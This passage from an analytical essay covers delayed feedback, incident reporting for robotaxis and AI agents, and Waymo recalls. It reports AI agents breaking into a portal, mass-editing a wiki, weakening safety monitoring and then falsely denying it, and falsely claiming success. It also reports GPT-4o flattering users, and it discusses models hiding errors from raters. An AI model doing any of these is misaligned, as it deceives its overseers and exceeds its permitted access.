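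Most flaws in AI-written software may never enter these databases, because the owner of, say, a private web shop with a flawed login page has little reason to apply for a CVE number. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly running vibe-coded applications it studied. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity, though a vulnerability causes harm only if someone exploits it.

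### Learning from late results

So far, the lag has only made counts misleading. It can also teach people the wrong lesson, even when they eventually see every result.

In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated a manager who divides workers' time among three activities and watches what happens to output. They made the problem easy by giving it one best division, half, a third and a sixth of the time, with output falling smoothly as the manager moved away from it. They tried four ways of learning. The simplest did more of whatever had coincided with good results. The most sophisticated started with the right form of the equation for output and only had to estimate its numbers.

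With no delay, all four came close to the best division, averaging between 94% and almost 100% of the maximum output after 240 periods. A manager who picked a division at random and never changed it averaged 74.5%.

The researchers then delayed the effect of the most valuable activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still treated that effect as immediate. As the delay grew, all four ways of learning ended up below 74.5%. On average, the manager would have done better by not learning at all. In many runs it also settled on a poor division and stopped experimenting, because every small change from there seemed to make things worse.

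Their factory example shows how this happens. A manager moves workers from production to improving the process and expects results in three months, but the improvement takes a year. After three months, output is lower because those workers have been producing less. The manager decides the programme has failed and moves them back to production. Output rises immediately, which seems to confirm the decision.

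Misjudging the delay caused most of the loss in output. In 3,000 further runs with varied settings, each extra period by which the manager misjudged the delay reduced output by between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on how the manager learned. A later paper, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), reports that all four methods reliably found the best solution when the manager judged the delay correctly.

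Delays affect people's decisions too. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, 249 people recruited online ran a simulated service company, choosing how well to pay staff and how to organise their work. Investing in staff was 50% more profitable in the long run but cost money up front. Participants played four practice rounds of 24 simulated quarters each, then chose a final strategy. Longer delays pushed them towards the cheap strategy with quick returns and lowered their profits. The effect was clear on average but small compared with the differences between people. Delay, random noise in the results and participants' backgrounds together explained only 3% to 7% of the variation.

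Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of delays. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports two experiments that included experienced managers, and longer delays drew them towards quick returns too. The managers were also more confident in their initial strategies, and they did worse than the general participants when the task didn't match their expectations.

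A company deciding how closely to check its agents is in a similar position. If it stops having a bookkeeper review an agent's entries, it saves the wages this month but doesn't discover the errors until the audit. By then it may have dropped the review in three other departments because the first trial seemed to go well. Learning may be harder with agents than it was in the experiments, because the participants eventually saw the full effect on profits, whereas a company may never learn about most of the harm.

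### Can trial and error fix what nobody sees?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) bases an argument about AI catastrophe on the same difficulty. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI, people will probably fix the dangerous problems in time. AI therefore kills us mostly in worlds where the process fails, and Wentworth concludes that safety research should concentrate on those worlds.

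People often suggest this could happen because AI improves so suddenly that nobody gets a second try, or because it deceives the people testing it. Wentworth thinks hidden problems are a simpler and more reliable cause. For example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. Some fix bugs, but removing the messages is easier, so the software starts failing silently, and the customers' experience gets worse even though the dashboard improves.

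Wentworth believes that training AI on people's ratings does the same thing. Raters mark down the mistakes they notice, so training removes those and leaves the ones people tend to overlook, even if nobody intends this. Laban and colleagues' finding that stronger models damage documents in less conspicuous ways fits the idea, but it doesn't show that training on ratings was the cause, since a more capable model may simply make fewer obvious mistakes.

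Some problems stay hidden because they take so long to appear. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people emerged over decades of mass use, so no short laboratory test would have revealed it.

Wentworth argues that humanity has survived companies' long history of hiding problems only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. Organisations that hide too much can also lose customers, go bankrupt or lose elections before the damage spreads, but this safeguard depends on people being able to tell who is failing them. For example, a customer whom a billing agent overcharges by 30 cents has no reason to switch to a competitor.

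A more serious weakness in the argument is that it divides the world into places where trial and error works and places where it fails. Training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so what matters is how much it does of each. If fixing 80% of the problems would be enough to avoid disaster, a method that raises the share fixed from 60% to 80% is valuable even though it leaves some hidden. Wentworth's side can reply that companies already have commercial reasons to fix whatever customers notice, so safety researchers add little by helping. That reply is persuasive for annoying failures in popular products, but less so for failures that customers would notice only after serious damage, where finding the problem early is especially valuable.

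Engineers can also learn by trial and error before a system causes harm in the real world. They can experiment on weaker systems, or on systems they can still switch off, and study how a model works inside. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it does so reliably. Its author thinks that attempting this with a superintelligent system would be reckless and would probably fail.

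Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes where hidden problems could lead without any single disaster. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes. It is worse at pursuing what people actually want, which is less crime. At first the two go together. As systems get better at lowering the number, they find ways to do so that have nothing to do with safety, such as discouraging complaints or hiding failures by the police. Similar gaps open up in business and politics, and people gradually lose their influence over where society is going. (A second part of the essay describes a more sudden breakdown, caused by AI systems that seek influence.)

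Such a system lowers p in the model above. If harm doubled every year while the chance of detecting it halved, the number of detected incidents would stay flat. Christiano writes that "there may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

Voters can still remove a government, and investors can still take their money elsewhere, if they can see that something is wrong. People can also measure the same thing in a second way. Governments survey the public about crime partly because police records miss so much of it, and a police force that discourages complaints doesn't change the survey answers. Christiano expects corrections like this to work until society becomes too complex for people to tell which measures need correcting. That prediction is about systems much more capable and complicated than a company's billing agent, whose overcharging would show up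 if someone compared a few hundred bills with the price list.

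## Who must report what, for crashes and for AI incidents

In the United States, a robotaxi operator must report a crash to the federal government even if the damage is minor, such as a dent in a parked van. Today's AI laws mostly cover deaths, serious injuries and disasters, so a company that discovers its billing agent has overcharged 50,000 customers probably doesn't have to report it under those laws.

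### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA sets the crash reporting rules in its Standing General Order (SGO), first issued in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to the companies it names, not to car owners or passengers. In May 2026 there were 106 of these companies, including vehicle makers, suppliers of driving systems and robotaxi operators.

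The SGO covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. The duties are stricter for automated driving:

| What happened | Robotaxi | Car with Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
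| A vehicle needed towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the robotaxi | No report | No report |
| A near miss | No report | No report |

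A crash counts if the system was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Without this rule, a system could hand control to a human just before impact and the crash would not count. A robotaxi can also be involved in a crash without touching anything. If it brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the operator may have to report the crash.

A robotaxi's collision with a parked car is therefore reportable even if the dent costs $300 to repair. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is not reportable, nor is blocking a street during a power cut. NHTSA can still investigate such events if it learns of them another way, as it did with the school bus incidents.

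The deadlines run from the day a company receives "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report even if it has not verified the information. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

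The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several duties. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They used to have to file an update after ten days, but now do so only when they learn something new about certain details. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about noteworthy crashes.

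The amendment removed some minor crashes from the robotaxi rules and ended most duplicate reporting by different companies. It also ended the requirement to file a report every month even when there was nothing to report. This saves paperwork, but when a company files nothing, it is now unclear whether it had no reportable crashes or failed to report one. Under the old rule, a company with no reportable crashes had to say so.

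NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. The last approval, from March 2023, lasted three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 26 May, NHTSA sought another three years and decided to leave the SGO unchanged. It called the request a "reinstatement", which suggests the earlier approval had lapsed. The SGO itself runs until April 2028.

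NHTSA plans to turn the SGO into a permanent regulation, but progress has been slow. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, written when the one-day rule still applied, gave that November as the expected date for a proposal. NHTSA was still planning the proposal in May 2026.

### Missing mileage and withheld narratives

The SGO requires companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven. A fleet with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has half the crash rate of one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, but looks five times worse in a simple count. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure.

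Several commenters asked NHTSA to fix problems like this when it sought renewal. It refused to require mileage, saying the SGO was designed to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, though it can request mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, since a regulator doesn't need a crash rate to notice that five cars have made the same strange turn. But it does need one to tell whether a rise in crashes comes from worse driving or just more driving.

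Duplicate reports make even the counts unreliable. One crash can produce an initial report, several updates and a report from a second company with different information. NHTSA gives these reports a shared incident number so users can match them, but the number may be missing or wrong if a report contains errors.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details such as the exact date and the end of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can also ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

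For most of a year, Tesla used this option to withhold the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that no other operator had withheld all its narratives. When Tesla released its narratives in May 2026, they showed that the automated system was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator had been driving the car in at least two. Anyone relying on the redacted reports might have blamed the software for those crashes.

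Tesla still withholds most details of its driver-assistance crashes. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches reports of these crashes with news stories about fatal crashes, which had often appeared as ordinary accidents.

NHTSA has also questioned whether Tesla reports crashes on time. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told the company that the agency had opened an audit after receiving many reports of crashes from several months or more earlier.

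### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which lets researchers compare crash rates per mile. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

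The researchers had to filter the raw SGO reports before making this comparison. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), they discarded about 25% of the reports because these were duplicates, described events off public roads or did not describe true crashes. They then read the narratives and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* also counts crashes too minor to report to the police in that 25%, so it is not entirely clear how many reports each step removed.

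Crash counts for human drivers are also incomplete. IIHS says that about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, as do a third of those with injuries. Suppose human drivers have 100 police-reported crashes over a certain distance and Waymo has 32, or 68% fewer. If human drivers had another 100 comparable crashes that the police never learned of, Waymo would have 84% fewer. The true figure is probably between 68% and 84%, because many unreported crashes are minor ones that the researchers would also have excluded for Waymo. For crashes with injuries, IIHS found that Waymo had 81% fewer per mile.

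The same method would not have worked for Tesla's robotaxis while the company withheld its crash narratives, and it would fail for any operator that kept its mileage private.

### What critics want from the SGO

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supports renewing the SGO but wants crash narratives to be confidential only in rare cases. It also objects to reporting deadlines that start only when a company learns of a crash. Ford's system for monitoring its cars' performance was not designed to send crash data. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver assistance from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Consumer Reports suggests requiring companies that can monitor their vehicles to find their own reportable crashes.

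The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, objects to continuing the SGO in its current form, though not to collecting data in general. It wants NHTSA to stop requiring reports on driver assistance systems, exclude crashes with only minor damage, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with a United Nations regulation. It argues that small bumps can easily exceed the $1,000 threshold because modern cars carry expensive sensors.

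NHTSA and the carmakers also disagree about cost. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each, for a total of $2.4 million in labour, or roughly $250 per report. The carmakers say this estimate leaves out most of the work, because they have to check every crash they hear about to find the few that qualify. Under a separate programme, they sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. The objection is fair, but it applies less to robotaxi operators, which monitor their own fleets and usually know whether the automated system was on.

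State officials have a practical reason to keep the SGO. AAMVA, which represents motor vehicle agencies in the United States and Canada, describes it in draft comments as the only mandatory system now providing timely data of this kind.

### Reporting laws for AI

AI laws use much higher thresholds than the SGO, and some duties have yet to start:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
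| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a major infrastructure failure | Originally August 2026, now December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
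| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Both EU duties concern a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

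Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those rules apply, because they determine which systems are high-risk.

Article 55 applies regardless of what a customer uses the model for. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers have two days to report a major infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, so someone must first notice the harm and trace it to the model.

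SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes a reality. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
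- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions, after amendments to the original bill, but has a shorter deadline.

For damage to property alone, the SGO's main threshold is $1,000 and California's is $1 billion. NHTSA is looking for defects in individual products, while California is trying to prevent catastrophes. But no equivalent of the SGO covers the ordinary mistakes of AI agents.

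### Four events under the AI laws

Of the four events below, the Medicare break-in and the wiki edits by OpenAI's agents are real, and the other two are hypothetical examples of ordinary office errors. A regulator or court could read the laws differently, particularly where the answer is unclear.

| Event | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California | New York, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
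| An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | No, not a high-risk system | Unclear | Probably not, since there was no known injury or catastrophic damage | Probably not |
| Agents make thousands of edits to a wiki | No, not a high-risk system | Unclear, but OpenAI sent the Commission a report | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent silently corrupts a company file | No, unless the system is high-risk and the harm serious | No, unless the harm is serious | No | No |
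| An agent sends a payment for the wrong amount | No, unless the system is high-risk and the harm serious | No, unless the harm is serious | No | No |

The Medicare break-in is a difficult case under Article 55. The code of practice lists cyberattacks among the breaches that developers should report within five days. But the portal was in Australia, and the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI was training or testing the agents in both real cases, so the exemption might apply.

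Neither office error is likely to be reportable, even if somebody notices it immediately. If an agent pays a supplier $900 too little, the supplier can complain and the company can pay the difference, but no AI regulator learns that the agent made the mistake. A thousand companies could each correct the same fault without realising they shared it.

Other laws fill part of this gap. EU data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to report a security breach that alters personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That might cover a corrupted customer file but would not cover the wrong number of olive oil cases in a ledger.

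### Deadlines start with discovery

None of these deadlines can start before somebody knows about the incident. The Medicare case shows how much difference this makes. OpenAI had documented the break-in of 19 June by 12 August. If the deadlines in the various laws had applied from that day, a report would have been due as follows:

| Deadline | Report due | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
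| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| OpenAI's actual email | 10 September | 83 |

Any of these deadlines would have brought the news at least two weeks sooner. But shortening the limit from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved only 12 more days, whereas apparently nobody knew for 54 days. The laws also require a report to a regulator, not necessarily to the victim.

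A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it a reason to search less thoroughly. A developer that never searches its agents' records will have fewer incidents to report than one that searches them every week. Consumer Reports' proposal for carmakers, if applied to AI developers, would address this by requiring them to look for incidents they are able to detect.

The proposal would be harder to apply to agents. A robotaxi operator has sensor data showing what its car hit, but an AI developer may have nothing to check an agent's work against. In the olive oil example, only the wholesaler has the delivery note that exposes the error, so companies using agents would have to share the duty to look. Neither American law requires those companies to report anything, and the EU's duties for users of AI apply mainly to high-risk systems.

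### What OpenAI has disclosed

After the wiki incident became public in September 2026, OpenAI argued that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing this kind of event. The claim is partly right, since none of the four laws clearly covers agents that flood a wiki with edits. But it is too broad if it means that OpenAI had no guidance. The EU's duty to report serious incidents had applied for more than a year, and the code of practice gave deadlines. A company can also contact a website's owner without waiting for a standard.

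OpenAI has since published much more. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Four days later, ABC News reported two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

That last case is close to the fourth kind of incident in California's law, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. It qualifies only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and developers will usually be the first to judge that for their own models.

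The disclosures give outsiders real cases to study, but they don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI decided which cases to publish, and the 19 cases could be a large or tiny share of the total. The SGO data has a similar problem because it lacks mileage, but outsiders can be fairly confident that it includes most of the serious robotaxi crashes.

### What a useful agent report would contain

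A report is useful if it helps others prevent the same failure. California's form covers only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Those details might be enough to alert an official but would seldom be enough to find the cause.

Ezell and colleagues suggest what else an investigator would need. They group the causes of agent incidents into features of the system, such as its training; circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's own reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, they recommend three kinds of evidence, which would each add something in the olive oil case:

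| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Activity log | The agent used the wrong filter name and received a count of 6,000 cases |
| System documentation | Which model the agent used, and whether its instructions told it to check totals |
| Information about tools | The delivery system ignores filter names it does not recognise |

An investigator who had only the log might conclude that the agent had made a careless mistake, and so correct the filter name. The information about tools shows that any other agent using the delivery system could make a similar mistake without getting an error message. The wholesaler could then change the system to reject unknown filters.

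The first report doesn't have to include all of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a report should contain and what companies should keep for investigators who ask for it. This would keep most private material out of a central database, but it works only if companies still have their logs when an incident is discovered late.

To avoid the SGO's weaknesses, an AI incident report should also state how many similar tasks the agent had done, so that others can calculate an incident rate. It should include when the error occurred, and when and how it was discovered. If suppliers discovered most of the reported wrong payments, for example, regulators would know that companies' own checks were missing them.

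In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that designers have to make: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

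If the regulator that receives a report can also fine the company, employees may be reluctant to describe their own mistakes. American aviation addresses this by letting pilots and others voluntarily report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A reporting system for AI incidents could likewise require reports of serious harm and offer a confidential channel for near misses. That channel would be less useful for silent failures, though, because employees can only report mistakes they notice.

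### How much should companies report?

The first argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones would produce too many reports. In the customer service simulations that Advani studied, 6% of conversations ended with an agent falsely claiming success. If a company's agents handled 10,000 conversations a day and failed at that rate, it would have 600 errors to report every day. If each report took two hours, as NHTSA allows for a crash report, the reports would take 1,200 hours, the daily work of 150 people. Real agents may fail less often and software could write most of the reports, but a regulator would still have to find the important ones.

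NHTSA's experience supports narrowing the reporting requirements somewhat. After reviewing thousands of reports, it concluded that reports of minor bumps were less likely to lead to useful action, and stopped collecting many of them. Privacy is another concern. NHTSA can fairly easily remove the last six digits of a vehicle's identification number, but an agent's log may have salaries, medical details and private emails scattered throughout.

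The argument for broader reporting triggers is that an incident's severity can be a poor guide to what people could learn from it. An agent that breaks into a portal and finds only harmless statistics has done little damage, but it could have broken into one full of medical records. Diffuse harm may never meet a threshold applied to each victim separately, no matter how large the total. And if companies report only dramatic failures, regulators will learn mostly about failures that people were already likely to notice.

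The SGO offers a partial answer because it uses other criteria besides damage to select crashes. An operator must report a $500 dent if its robotaxi hit the other car, but not if the other car hit the robotaxi, because the first case is more likely to reveal a driving fault. A similar rule for AI agents could require a report whenever an agent gained unauthorized access, even if it did no damage.

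For small errors, companies could report each fault once rather than every harm it causes. The company with the overcharging billing agent would then file one report instead of 50,000. If the SGO's $1,000 threshold applied to the total overcharged, the agent would reach it in about two days. The company would still have to discover that the small overcharges had a common cause, and under a rule like the SGO's, the time allowed for reporting would start only then.

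## Recalls of driverless fleets and the lack of an equivalent for agents

Reporting a crash to a regulator doesn't fix the fault behind it. American law also requires vehicle recalls, in which a company that finds a safety defect must disclose it and fix every affected vehicle free of charge. Waymo's recalls are mostly software updates, and the company has sometimes finished the update before filing the paperwork.

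### How a recall works

Under federal law, a flaw in a vehicle's design, construction or performance is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if it hasn't hurt anyone. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled on wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks. It held that a vehicle is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, and that "significant" means only more than a trivial number.

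A company must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that it has such a defect. Its report describes the fault, the number of affected units, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy, and NHTSA publishes it. If the company refuses to act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

Waymo filed one of these reports in December 2025, after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the fault to a conflict between the requirements to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the driving system predicted what other road users would do, the system sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still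 flashing.

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, one per car, and Waymo reported that 100% of them had the defect. Every car running the same software has the same flaw, whereas a manufacturer may have to recall thousands of cars to find the few with a bad weld.

Waymo's chronology shows how the company moved from a single event to a recall:

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Waymo's own monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on, later judged the first known case |
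| October | Engineers looked into a rising rate of such events and found the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updated every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall |

The recall decision came 15 days after the last car received the fix. In between, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

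In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, then reports how many have brought their cars in. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from NHTSA to Waymo about a later recall, sets out a schedule of eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. This reporting is close to a formality for Waymo, because it owns all the affected cars and can fix them all within days without having to contact other owners.

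Because Waymo had to state a cause and a date, outsiders can compare its account with other evidence, and the two don't match very well. Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which it deployed widely in mid-September. But Austin's cases began in the first week of classes in August, and Atlanta's began in May. A few cars may have received the release early, which could explain some of the August cases but not those in May. The cars probably passed buses for at least one other reason. Waymo mentioned "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses in the same update, but didn't describe them.

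### Did the school-bus fix work?

NHTSA can also open a recall query to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. On 6 November 2026 it opened one into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead to a new or wider recall.

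The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The fault Waymo described had existed for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA then had almost a year to collect later incidents. If, for illustration, Waymo's cars had passed 40 buses in the eight school weeks before the fix and 60 in the roughly 36 school weeks after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.7. Waymo's fleet also grew over the year, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Still, a complete fix should have left almost no incidents.

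Only NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with real numbers, because the published summary marks the total count as confidential. Austin's figures are public but too small to support firm conclusions. Passings fell from about 1.5 a week up to 20 November to about one a week from then to mid-January, excluding the holidays, with five in the later period. If the old rate had continued, the chance of five or fewer passings in that period would have been about one in four.

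The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separately investigating two of the January incidents. It looks for causes and makes recommendations but can't order a recall. One of the two buses was on a route for children with special needs. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This may mean the cars now stop, but citations depend on the bus having a camera.

### Freeway construction zones, twice

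As with the school-bus recall, a recall over construction zones involved later incidents of a similar kind. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and filed a recall on 12 June, before the remedy was finished. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car had new software.

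About three months later it happened again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filings for a new recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another tried to get past police officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and a driver's video of the incident spread widely.

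Within a week, California's DMV had barred Waymo from freeways, effective 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then left freeways in its other markets too, where California's order didn't apply.

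On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy yet, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. The other covers intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

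Rivers takes a figure of 4,488 vehicles for both recalls from the filings. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871, which is the number in the June recall. With two earlier examples, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recent record looks like this:

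| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | State of the repair at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Complete since December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Complete since 17 November |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix in development |
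| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving, with new software in every car by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a fix in development |
| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to people directing traffic | 4,488 | Complete since 6 November |

In three of the six cases, the repair was already done, so the recall added only a public record. Anyone can look up what Waymo thought was wrong, which cars had the fault and when the fix was complete. When cars kept passing buses, NHTSA could sort the incidents by date and ask Waymo about a specific claim.

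The recall process is slow, though. NHTSA opened its query 354 days after Waymo finished the school-bus update, whereas California changed Waymo's permit six days after the incident on Route 101. A permit lets a regulator stop an activity while the cause is still unknown, but nobody needs one to run an AI agent on a company's accounts.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can change it even faster than Waymo can update its cars. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

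OpenAI published an account of the causes on 2 May. Among other changes, the company had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

This is roughly what a recall report would contain, and OpenAI wrote it within a week. But OpenAI chose to publish it and could have replaced the model without explanation. No regulator was responsible for checking whether the older version solved the problem. It was also easier for OpenAI to respond quickly because flattery is easy to notice. Fewer people would have complained if an update had made the model slightly worse at reading invoices. Going back to an old version also doesn't require anyone to understand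 the new one.

The withdrawal changed only what ChatGPT wrote from then on. A user the model had encouraged to put their savings into a poor business plan still had the advice, and may already have acted on it.

### What a recall of an agent would lack

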